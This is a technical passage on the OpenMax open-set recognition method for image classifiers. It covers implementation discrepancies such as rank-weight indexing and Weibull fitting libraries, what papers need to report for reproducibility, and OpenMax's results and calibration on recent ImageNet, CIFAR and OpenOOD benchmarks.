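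PyTorch-OOD moved away from libMR in stages. Safety's *Pytorch-ood*, a copy of the release notes, lists "removed libmr dependency" under version 0.1.7. But version 0.1.9 still included a warning that OpenMax needed libMR, that libMR was broken, and that users had to install it by hand. Both statements can be true if the developers had only stopped installing libMR automatically, since the rest of PyTorch-OOD worked without it. By version 0.2.2, the warning was gone from the source code.

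The replacement is most likely SciPy, a scientific library that can fit Weibull distributions. PyTorch-OOD's *A Library for Out-of-Distribution Detection with PyTorch* lists SciPy among the four required packages for version 0.3.0 and does not mention libMR. This evidence is indirect, because the library could need SciPy for other methods. The example script still includes instructions to install libMR, but they appear to be out of date.

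VAST's developers rewrote libMR in PyTorch so that it can run on graphics processors. They caution that the Weibull parameters from their version may differ slightly from libMR's in certain cases.

Whether a slight difference matters depends on the size of the logits. If only the top class, with logit v₁ and rank weight r, contributes to the unknown activation, the gap between the unknown activation and what remains of v₁ is:

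v̂₀ − v̂₁ = v₁ × (2rF₁ − 1)

A change in F₁ therefore changes the gap by 2rv₁ times as much. In the earlier table of fits, a dog at distance 8 had an F of 0.53 with a shift of 5 and 0.47 without one. If α is 10, so that r is 0.9, and we ignore the other classes, the two fits give "unknown" probabilities of 0.45 and 0.35 when v₁ is 4, and 0.28 and 0.04 when v₁ is 20. The same disagreement between two libraries can therefore matter much more on a network with larger values of v₁.

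Larger disagreements most likely come from how implementations handle the shift. libMR fixes it before fitting, whereas SciPy's general fitting routine estimates it together with the scale and shape unless the programmer fixes it. This joint estimation can fail for the reason given in the calibration section.

### Counting ranks from zero

Algorithm 2 numbers the top classes from 1 to α and gives class i the rank weight (α − i) / α. Python numbers list items from 0, so a programmer who uses list positions in the same formula gets (α + 1 − i) / α in the paper's numbering. When α is 10, this raises the top class's rank weight from 0.9 to 1 and the tenth's from 0 to 0.1. Neal and colleagues dropped the rank weight in their 2018 comparison.

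The next table shows the results of all three versions on the worked example from the section on Algorithm 2. The logits are 8, 5 and 1 for "dog", "cat" and "horse", and α is 3. F for "dog" is 0.02 in the near case and 0.90 in the far case. In both cases, F is 0.95 for "cat" and 0.99 for "horse".

| Rank weight | Near case: dog | Near case: unknown | Far case: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| (α − i) / α, as published | 0.986 | 0.002 | 0.911 |
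| (α + 1 − i) / α | 0.982 | 0.015 | 0.9998 |
| None | 0.874 | 0.126 | 0.99999 |

If ε is below 0.87, all three versions accept the near photograph and reject the far one. Without a rank weight, though, "unknown" gets a probability of 0.126 for a photograph that matches the dog mean almost perfectly, only because the photograph doesn't look like a cat or a horse. The rank weight was meant to limit this effect.

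When α is small, the choice of formula can change whether an input is classified as unknown. With the published weight and α = 2, the unknown class can never outscore a top class with a positive logit, and the far photograph was classified as a cat with a probability of 0.55. Counting ranks from zero gives the top two classes weights of 1 and 1/2, which raises the probability of "unknown" to 0.999. The top class then loses more activation than it keeps once F₁ exceeds 0.5, whatever the value of α.

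Ge and colleagues used α = 2 when they compared G-OpenMax with ordinary OpenMax on MNIST. Ordinary OpenMax was at a disadvantage in those tests if their program used the published rank weight, but not if it counted ranks from zero. Bisgin and colleagues also selected α = 2 for one of their networks, and that value is hard to interpret without knowing which rank weight they used.

### Which classes to revise

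Algorithm 2 revises the α classes with the highest logits. At least one independent implementation instead revises the α classes whose means are closest to the input. For a typical image of a dog, both rules usually rank the same class first, since "dog" has both the highest logit and the nearest mean. They can select different classes for the unusual inputs that OpenMax is supposed to catch.

Suppose a photograph has logits of 5 for "dog", 4 for "cat" and 1 for "horse", but is closest to the cat mean and farthest from the dog mean. The Weibull fits give F = 1 for "dog", 0 for "cat" and 1 for "horse". With α = 3 and the published rank weights assigned in order of logits, "dog" loses two thirds of its activation, and OpenMax predicts "cat" with a probability of 0.60. If the program instead ranks the classes by closeness, "dog" comes third, so its rank weight is 0 and it keeps its full logit.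 OpenMax then predicts "dog" with a probability of 0.72, even though F has its maximum value for that class.

The problem can be worse with many classes. A fooling image may have a very high logit for "baseball" even though the means of ten other classes are closer to the image than the baseball mean is. A program that revises only the ten closest classes would leave the "baseball" logit unchanged and probably accept the image.

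### Three scores, three rankings

OpenMax returns a class or "unknown", but benchmarks usually need one number per input. *PyTorch-OOD* (Kirchheim, Filax and Ortmeier, 2022), which introduced the library of the same name, treats detection as a choice between two categories and requires every detector to give more unusual inputs higher scores. The paper acknowledges that OpenMax might not fit this assumption, but argues that most methods can be reformulated to meet it.

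An OpenMax implementation can score how unknown an input is in at least three ways. PyTorch-OOD returns the unknown class's activation before softmax. A program could also return the unknown class's probability after softmax. Bisgin and colleagues use the highest known-class probability, and treat an input as more unknown the lower this probability is. The unknown activation still affects this score through softmax.

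The three scores can put the same inputs in three different orders. The invented inputs below use α = 3 and the published rank weight. "Horse" has a rank weight of 0 in each, so its F does not matter.

| Input | Logits | F for dog, cat | Unknown activation | P(unknown) | Highest known probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | (20, 12, 2) | 0.02, 0.95 | 4.07 | 0.0000002 | 0.99999 |
| Fox (unknown class) | (6, 1, 0) | 0.60, 0.60 | 2.60 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
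| Blurred dog or cat | (9, 9, 4) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.00006 | 0.498 |

The clear dog is the most unusual of the three inputs by unknown activation. It has a high "cat" logit and lies far from the cat mean, so OpenMax moves 3.8 from "cat" to the unknown class. The remaining "dog" activation is much larger, at 19.7, but the unknown activation score ignores it. Softmax compares the two, and the clear dog is the least unusual input by both of the other scores.

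Ranking by P(unknown) puts the fox first. Ranking by the highest known probability puts the blurred photograph first, because that probability can be low either when the model is uncertain between two known classes or when the input matches all of them poorly. For these two inputs, P(unknown) adds information to the known probabilities, although Bisgin and colleagues argue that it adds none.

If we count the dog and the blurred photograph as known and the fox as unknown, the AUROC is 0.5 for the unknown activation, 1 for P(unknown) and 0.5 for the highest known probability. Another score would do best on a different set of three inputs. For example, an unknown animal halfway between a dog and a cat, close enough to both means for F to be 0, would look just like the blurred photograph, and only the highest known probability would flag it.

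The scores also need different thresholds. The two probabilities lie between 0 and 1, while the unknown activation has no upper limit and grows with the network's logits, so a threshold of 3 on the unknown activation might reject nearly every input on one network and none on another.

### What a paper needs to report

Kirchheim and colleagues distinguish irreproducible results caused by chance, such as a network's random starting weights, from those caused by differences between programs. Fixing the random seed controls much of the chance variation, but the conclusions may then hold only for that seed. A fixed seed does not remove differences between programs, which include most of the differences described above.

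To make an OpenMax result reproducible, a paper has to state:

- **Network and inputs:** the trained weights, the preparation of the images, and the number of crops. Kirchheim and colleagues note that many papers use custom versions of the same network, which makes exact figures hard to reproduce without the original code.
- **Activation vector:** the layer by name and the number of values in it, since "penultimate" is ambiguous.
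- **Distance:** the full formula, including any weight or multiplier, and whether a multiplier also applies at test time.
- **Calibration images:** how many each class has after the exclusion of misclassified images, and any further filter, such as the confidence limit in C²T-OpenMax.
- **Weibull fit:** the tail size, the library and its version, and how it sets the shift.
- **Revision:** α, the rule that selects the classes, and the rank weight as a formula.
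- **Output:** the score behind each reported measure, and ε if the method makes decisions.
- **Tuning:** the settings tried, the measure used to choose among them, and the source of any unknown examples.

Publishing a few activation vectors with their class means, Weibull parameters and expected outputs would help implementers catch most mistakes in the revision step. OpenMax is deterministic once the network and the calibration are fixed, so two correct programs must agree on these inputs up to rounding. The far photograph would already serve as such a test. A program that follows the corrected Algorithm 2 gives "unknown" a probability of 0.911, and one that counts ranks from zero gives 0.9998.

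## How OpenMax scores on later benchmarks

On newer networks, OpenMax usually still beats a softmax threshold when the unknown classes look very different from the known ones. The advantage shrinks or disappears when the classes look similar, and newer methods often do better than OpenMax in either case. In the most detailed recent study, van den Bergh and colleagues (2026) combined five ways of training a network with five ways of scoring its outputs, including OpenMax.

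### Correct classification rate at a fixed false positive rate

Many of the results below use the correct classification rate (CCR) at a fixed false positive rate (FPR). These are the two rates that the OSCR curve plots against each other. For a threshold θ, they are:

CCR(θ) = (known images with the correct label and a score of at least θ) / (all known images)

FPR(θ) = (unknown images with a score of at least θ) / (all unknown images)

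For OpenMax, the score is the highest known-class probability. At an FPR of 1%, the threshold accepts 50 of 5,000 unknown images. A CCR of 0.65 at that threshold means the classifier accepts and correctly labels 65% of the known images. CCR can't exceed the classifier's accuracy when it rejects nothing.

Sometimes no threshold gives the required FPR. If 3% of the unknown images have a score that rounds to exactly 1, a threshold must accept all of them or none.

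### The 2026 comparison

Van den Bergh and colleagues used the three ImageNet protocols that Palechor and colleagues designed in 2022:

| Protocol | Known classes | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Dogs | Distant categories such as vehicles, devices and food |
| P2 | Some hunting dogs | Other four-legged animals |
| P3 | A mixture of categories | Other classes from the same categories |

The ResNet-50 networks were trained from scratch, so they had never seen the unknown classes. The table gives the results for ordinary training on known classes only.

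| Method | CCR at 1% FPR: P1 | P2 | P3 | AUROC: P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 0.534 | 0.218 | 0.214 | 0.953 | 0.801 | 0.864 |
| OpenMax | 0.650 | 0.245 | 0.209 | 0.987 | 0.834 | 0.864 |
| Maximum logit | 0.641 | 0.250 | 0.146 | 0.985 | 0.878 | 0.877 |
| PostMax | 0.659 | 0.305 | 0.177 | 0.980 | 0.882 | 0.887 |
| GHOST | 0.714 | 0.303 | 0.201 | 0.991 | 0.889 | 0.886 |

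OpenMax's CCR is 11.6 percentage points higher than the softmax threshold's on P1 and 2.7 points higher on P2. On P3 it is half a point lower, a difference that could easily be chance, since each ImageNet figure appears to come from a single trained network. A threshold on the highest logit, which needs no calibration, has a CCR slightly lower than OpenMax's on P1, slightly higher on P2, and much lower on P3.

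The pattern was the same for ARPL, a training method that pushes each class away from a learned point representing everything outside the class. OpenMax raised CCR from 0.548 to 0.661 on P1 and from 0.244 to 0.295 on P2, but only from 0.215 to 0.217 on P3.

These comparisons set the threshold using the unknown test images. Van den Bergh and colleagues also set a threshold using validation data, as Cruz and colleagues had recommended, and measured the share of test images handled correctly, giving known and unknown images equal weight. By this measure, OpenMax scored higher than softmax on P1 (86.2% versus 83.7%) and P2 (77.1% versus 76.4%), but slightly lower on P3 (78.0% versus 78.2%).

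OpenMax also beat the softmax threshold on small images, but the maximum logit beat both. On CIFAR+10, the CCR at 1% FPR was 0.678 for OpenMax, 0.638 for softmax and 0.725 for the maximum logit. On CIFAR+50, the scores were 0.584, 0.542 and 0.611, in the same order. The standard deviations over five trials were between 0.03 and 0.05, so OpenMax's lead over softmax is less certain here than on P1.

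GHOST is an especially useful comparison because it also stores a mean for each class but fits no Weibull distribution. A team that included Boult published it in 2025. For the class with the highest logit, GHOST measures how far each deep feature lies from the class mean, in standard deviations, and adds up these distances. It then divides the logit by the sum:

GHOST score = v₁ / (|φ₁ − μ₁| / σ₁ + |φ₂ − μ₂| / σ₂ + …)

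The comparison method clearly beat OpenMax on P1 and P2, so OpenMax's way of using class means is not the best for those tests. But on CIFAR+10, the comparison method's CCR at 1% FPR was 0.281, less than half of OpenMax's.

Van den Bergh and colleagues attribute much of the success of GHOST, PostMax and the maximum logit to their use of the length of the feature vector. Their version of OpenMax uses cosine distance, which ignores length. They did not test the original combined distance.

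Another of their results suggests that the VAST toolkit, which they used for OpenMax, counts ranks from zero. In one set of CIFAR+50 experiments, their search returned α = 1 in all five trials. Under the published rank weight, this setting leaves every known logit unchanged, so accuracy without rejection should have stayed at 97.7%, but it fell to 97.4%.

### How the metric and the training can change the winner

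Bisgin and colleagues tested OpenMax on the same three protocols in 2024, also with ResNet-50 and VAST, and got a less favourable result. The table shows their scores on unknown classes for networks trained only on known classes. "None" means that no threshold gave the required FPR.

| Protocol | Method | CCR at 0.1% FPR | At 1% | At 10% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Softmax threshold | 0.077 | 0.319 | 0.550 | 0.881 |
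| P1 | Maximum logit | 0.142 | 0.503 | 0.656 | 0.969 |
| P1 | OpenMax | 0.279 | 0.554 | 0.616 | 0.920 |
| P2 | Softmax threshold | none | 0.189 | 0.440 | 0.773 |
| P2 | Maximum logit | 0.043 | 0.280 | 0.501 | 0.852 |
| P2 | OpenMax | 0.083 | 0.173 | 0.416 | 0.759 |
| P3 | Softmax threshold | none | none | 0.540 | 0.801 |
| P3 | Maximum logit | 0.084 | 0.211 | 0.519 | 0.836 |
| P3 | OpenMax | none | none | 0.546 | 0.810 |

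On P1, OpenMax is better than the maximum logit if the system may accept only 1% of unknown images, but worse if it may accept 10%. OpenMax also has the lower AUROC.

The two metrics can disagree because AUROC compares every known image with every unknown one, while CCR at 1% FPR depends on the few unknown images with the highest scores. Suppose a test has 100 known images, all labelled correctly, and 100 unknown ones. Method A gives two unknown images the highest scores and ranks every known image above the other 98. Its AUROC is 0.98, but its CCR at 1% FPR is 0, because a threshold that accepts only one unknown image rejects every known one. Method B ranks 60 known images above all the unknown ones and the other 40 below them. Its AUROC and its CCR at 1% FPR are both 0.60.

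OpenMax somewhat resembles method B. Bisgin and colleagues found that it gives most unknown images very low scores but also sharply lowers the scores of many known ones. They strongly discourage using AUROC for open-set tests, partly because it doesn't measure whether the predicted label is correct. CCR at a low FPR is more relevant for a system that can tolerate very few accepted unknowns.

On P2, OpenMax was 1.6 points behind the softmax threshold at 1% FPR in 2024 but 2.7 points ahead in 2026. Its AUROC on P1 was 0.049 below that of the maximum logit in 2024 and 0.002 above it in 2026. The later networks classified P1 more accurately (77.4%, up from 67.8%), and van den Bergh and colleagues trained them with a different optimiser.

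They also tuned OpenMax differently. Bisgin and colleagues chose the settings with the highest sum of CCRs at four false positive rates, which gave tail sizes from 250 to 1,000. The later search maximised the area under the whole OSCR curve and selected tail sizes of 750, 750 and 100 for the three protocols with ordinary training. The published results do not separate the effect of this change from that of better training.

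### Training with real negative examples

Both teams also trained networks with real negative examples, which are images from classes that are neither known nor part of the final unknown set. On P1, where the known classes are dogs, the negatives are other four-legged animals.

One such method is the Entropic Open-Set (EOS) loss. For an image of a known class, it trains the network to give the correct class a probability of 1, as in ordinary training. For a negative image, it trains the network to give all classes equal probabilities, so with dog, cat and horse the target is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The network learns to be uncertain about negatives without an extra class for them.

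The next table gives OpenMax's CCR at 1% FPR in the tests by Bisgin and colleagues. The negative test images are new photographs, but their classes appeared in EOS training.

| Protocol | Images to reject | Ordinary training | EOS training |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Negative classes | 0.309 | 0.627 |
| P1 | Unknown classes | 0.554 | 0.586 |
| P2 | Negative classes | 0.123 | 0.365 |
| P2 | Unknown classes | 0.173 | 0.265 |
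| P3 | Negative classes | none | 0.351 |
| P3 | Unknown classes | none | 0.291 |

The gain on P1 was 32 points for negative classes but 3 for unknown ones. Real negatives therefore help most when the same kinds of object appear in later use. For example, training a wildlife camera on photographs of the livestock that often walk past it would help it reject livestock, but would help less with an unanticipated species.

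OpenMax with EOS training had the highest CCR at 1% FPR of the 15 combinations tested on the unknown classes of P1. A softmax threshold on the same network reached 0.408, so OpenMax added 18 points even with the better training.

The 2026 results do not repeat this. Van den Bergh and colleagues used Outlier Exposure, which they describe as essentially equivalent to EOS except for how it weights the negatives. With this training, OpenMax changed CCR at 1% FPR by no more than 0.6 points on any of the three protocols. The search chose a tail size of only 10 each time, so OpenMax probably reduced the logits of very few images. A small tail makes sense if the network has already learned to give unknown images low probabilities, but it limits how much OpenMax can change the results.

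They also found that this kind of training can damage the classifier. It teaches the network to produce short feature vectors for negatives, but it also shrinks the vectors of known classes that look like the negatives, which they call "magnitude collapse". In an experiment with handwritten characters, this mainly affected the digits 1 and 9, which resemble the letters "i", "l", "g" and "q" among the negatives.

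Putting the negatives in an extra class avoided the problem, because the network needs long feature vectors to give that class a high probability. With this training, OpenMax raised CCR at 1% FPR from 0.258 to 0.336 on P2, but lowered it from 0.245 to 0.225 on P3. GHOST did better than OpenMax on all three protocols, with 0.401 on P2. Bisgin and colleagues had found that the extra class did worse than EOS, but they gave negatives less weight when training with it.

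### Class means on modern networks

Boult himself later concluded in *COSTARR*, written with Ryan Rabinowitz, Steve Cruz and Walter Scheirer, that neither OpenMax nor the Extreme Value Machine worked "much better than just using a good close-set classifier". The paper cites Vaze and colleagues for this and does not test OpenMax, so it is not independent evidence against the method.

COSTARR's experiments support one part of OpenMax, the comparison with class means. COSTARR takes the input's deep features, and the same features multiplied by the predicted class's weights, and compares both with their averages for that class. It then multiplies the similarity by the normalised top logit.

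In one experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues kept only the comparison of deep features. This version predicts the class whose mean has the highest cosine similarity to the input, and rejects the input if that similarity is too low. Like OpenMax, it uses means of correctly classified training images, but it has no Weibull fit and no unknown class. The scores below are areas under the OSCR curve, which summarise performance over all thresholds. The known classes are ImageNet's 1,000, and the unknown images come from NINCO, a collection checked for overlap with those classes.

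| Network | Softmax threshold | Maximum logit | Class means only | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.664 | 0.625 | 0.681 | 0.699 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.754 | 0.735 | 0.773 | 0.782 |
| Hiera-H | 0.760 | 0.706 | 0.809 | 0.812 |

Comparing inputs with class means alone also outperformed both thresholds on these networks with each of the three other sets of unknown images. This comparison therefore still works on much newer networks, and its advantage doesn't require a Weibull distribution. Running OpenMax on the same features would show whether its additional steps help or hurt.

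The network matters more than the scoring method here. Switching from ResNet-50 to Hiera-H raises the softmax threshold's score by 0.096, while switching from the softmax threshold to COSTARR on ResNet-50 raises the score by 0.035.

### Near and far unknowns in OpenOOD

The OpenOOD benchmark suite reports separate scores for "near" and "far" unknowns. The first edition, *OpenOOD* (2022), defines near unknowns as images that differ from the training data only in the objects they show. Far unknowns also differ in the kind of image, such as handwritten digits when the training images are photographs.

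*Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) lists OpenMax's AUROC for ImageNet in that edition:

| Group | Unknown images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Species | 0.708 |
| Near | iNaturalist | 0.795 |
| Near | OpenImage-O | 0.815 |
| Near | ImageNet-O | 0.321 |
| Far | Textures | 0.789 |
| Far | MNIST | 0.909 |

The averages are 0.660 for near unknowns and 0.849 for far ones, but much of the gap comes from ImageNet-O. The images in this dataset were selected from those that a ResNet-50 network had classified with high confidence. About two thirds of the time, OpenMax rates an ImageNet-O image as more likely to be known than an image from a known class. Without ImageNet-O, the near average would be 0.773. The fooling images, another unusual set of unknowns, also had a large effect on the overall result of the original experiment.

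Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) changed the groups in the latest edition, *OpenOOD v1.5*. They moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O from near to far, and used two difficult collections, NINCO and SSB-hard, as the near group for ImageNet. They grouped the collections by how well detection methods performed on them, because ImageNet's classes are too varied to define nearness by meaning. Near scores and far scores therefore can't be compared across the two editions.

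In the latest edition of OpenOOD, OpenMax has a near-OOD AUROC of 0.876 on CIFAR-10, far above the 0.695 that Neal and colleagues reported in 2018. Besides using a different network, OpenOOD treats all ten CIFAR-10 classes as known and takes unknown images from other collections, while Neal and colleagues held out four of the ten classes as unknown. No method came first on every OpenOOD dataset.

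Researchers often reuse these scores. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) takes its comparison figures, including those for OpenMax, from earlier papers and the OpenOOD leaderboard. When several papers report the same OpenMax score, it may therefore come from a single experiment.

A newer test avoids some of the overlap between known and unknown classes. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) used an industrial sorting machine to photograph more than three million small objects, such as nuts and grains, one class at a time, and cleaned the machine between classes. They tested 22 detection methods that need no retraining and concluded that reliable detection remains unsolved, even for far unknowns.

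### Is the unknown probability calibrated?

A probability is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted event happens. For example, 80% of the inputs that OpenMax gives a 0.8 probability of being unknown should be unknown. None of the scores above measure calibration, because a method can rank inputs well without being calibrated.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) measured OpenMax's calibration with six known and four unknown classes. It used the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. If a classifier is 90% confident on every input but right on only 60%, its ECE is 0.30.

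They also applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the logits by one number chosen on validation data. The results for ResNet on CIFAR-10 were:

| Test | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| No unknown classes | 0.069 | 0.011 |
| Unknown classes, softmax threshold | 0.346 | 0.230 |
| Unknown classes, OpenMax | 0.335 | 0.197 |

OpenMax was poorly calibrated even after scaling, with an average gap of about 20 percentage points. Its ECE after scaling was lower than the softmax threshold's in four of six combinations of network and dataset, and higher in the other two. Its Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, was worse in all six, before and after scaling. To calculate this score for the softmax threshold, Lyu and colleagues had to construct a probability that an input is unknown, so the comparison partly reflects their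 formula.

The ECE figures combine predictions of known classes with predictions of "unknown", and there is no separate figure for the unknown probability. They are strong evidence that OpenMax's output as a whole is not calibrated, but a user cannot work out from them how often an input with an unknown probability of 0.8 is really unknown. In the score distributions that Bisgin and colleagues plotted, nearly all the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, even though the methods made many mistakes.

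### Why the share of unknown inputs matters

Even if OpenMax's unknown probability were perfectly calibrated on a benchmark, it would not stay calibrated where the share of unknown inputs was different, because, like F, it does not account for how common such inputs are.

Suppose OpenMax is calibrated on a test in which half the inputs are unknown. Among inputs with an unknown probability of 0.8, there are then four unknown inputs for every known one. If unknown inputs become rarer but otherwise look the same, this ratio falls in proportion:

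new ratio = 4 × (share of unknown inputs) / (share of known inputs)

| Share of inputs that are unknown | OpenMax's unknown probability | Actual share unknown among these inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80 | 4% |
| 10% | 0.80 | 31% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 80% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 97% |

This correction requires knowing the share of unknown inputs, which users usually don't know in advance. Temperature scaling does not provide that share either. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the validation images came from the training data, so they contained only known classes, while 40% of the test images belonged to unknown classes.

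The share of unknown inputs also determines whether rejecting inputs is worthwhile. In the 2024 results for P1, the plain network labelled 67.8% of known images correctly. OpenMax at 1% FPR labelled 55.4% correctly and rejected 99% of unknown images. If all errors count equally, including the rejection of a known image, OpenMax gives more correct responses than the plain network only when more than about 11% of inputs are unknown. On P2, where OpenMax labelled 17.3% of known images correctly, the share must exceed 34%. A system that receives fewer unknown inputs would need a lower threshold, unless accepting an unknown input is much worse than rejecting a known one.
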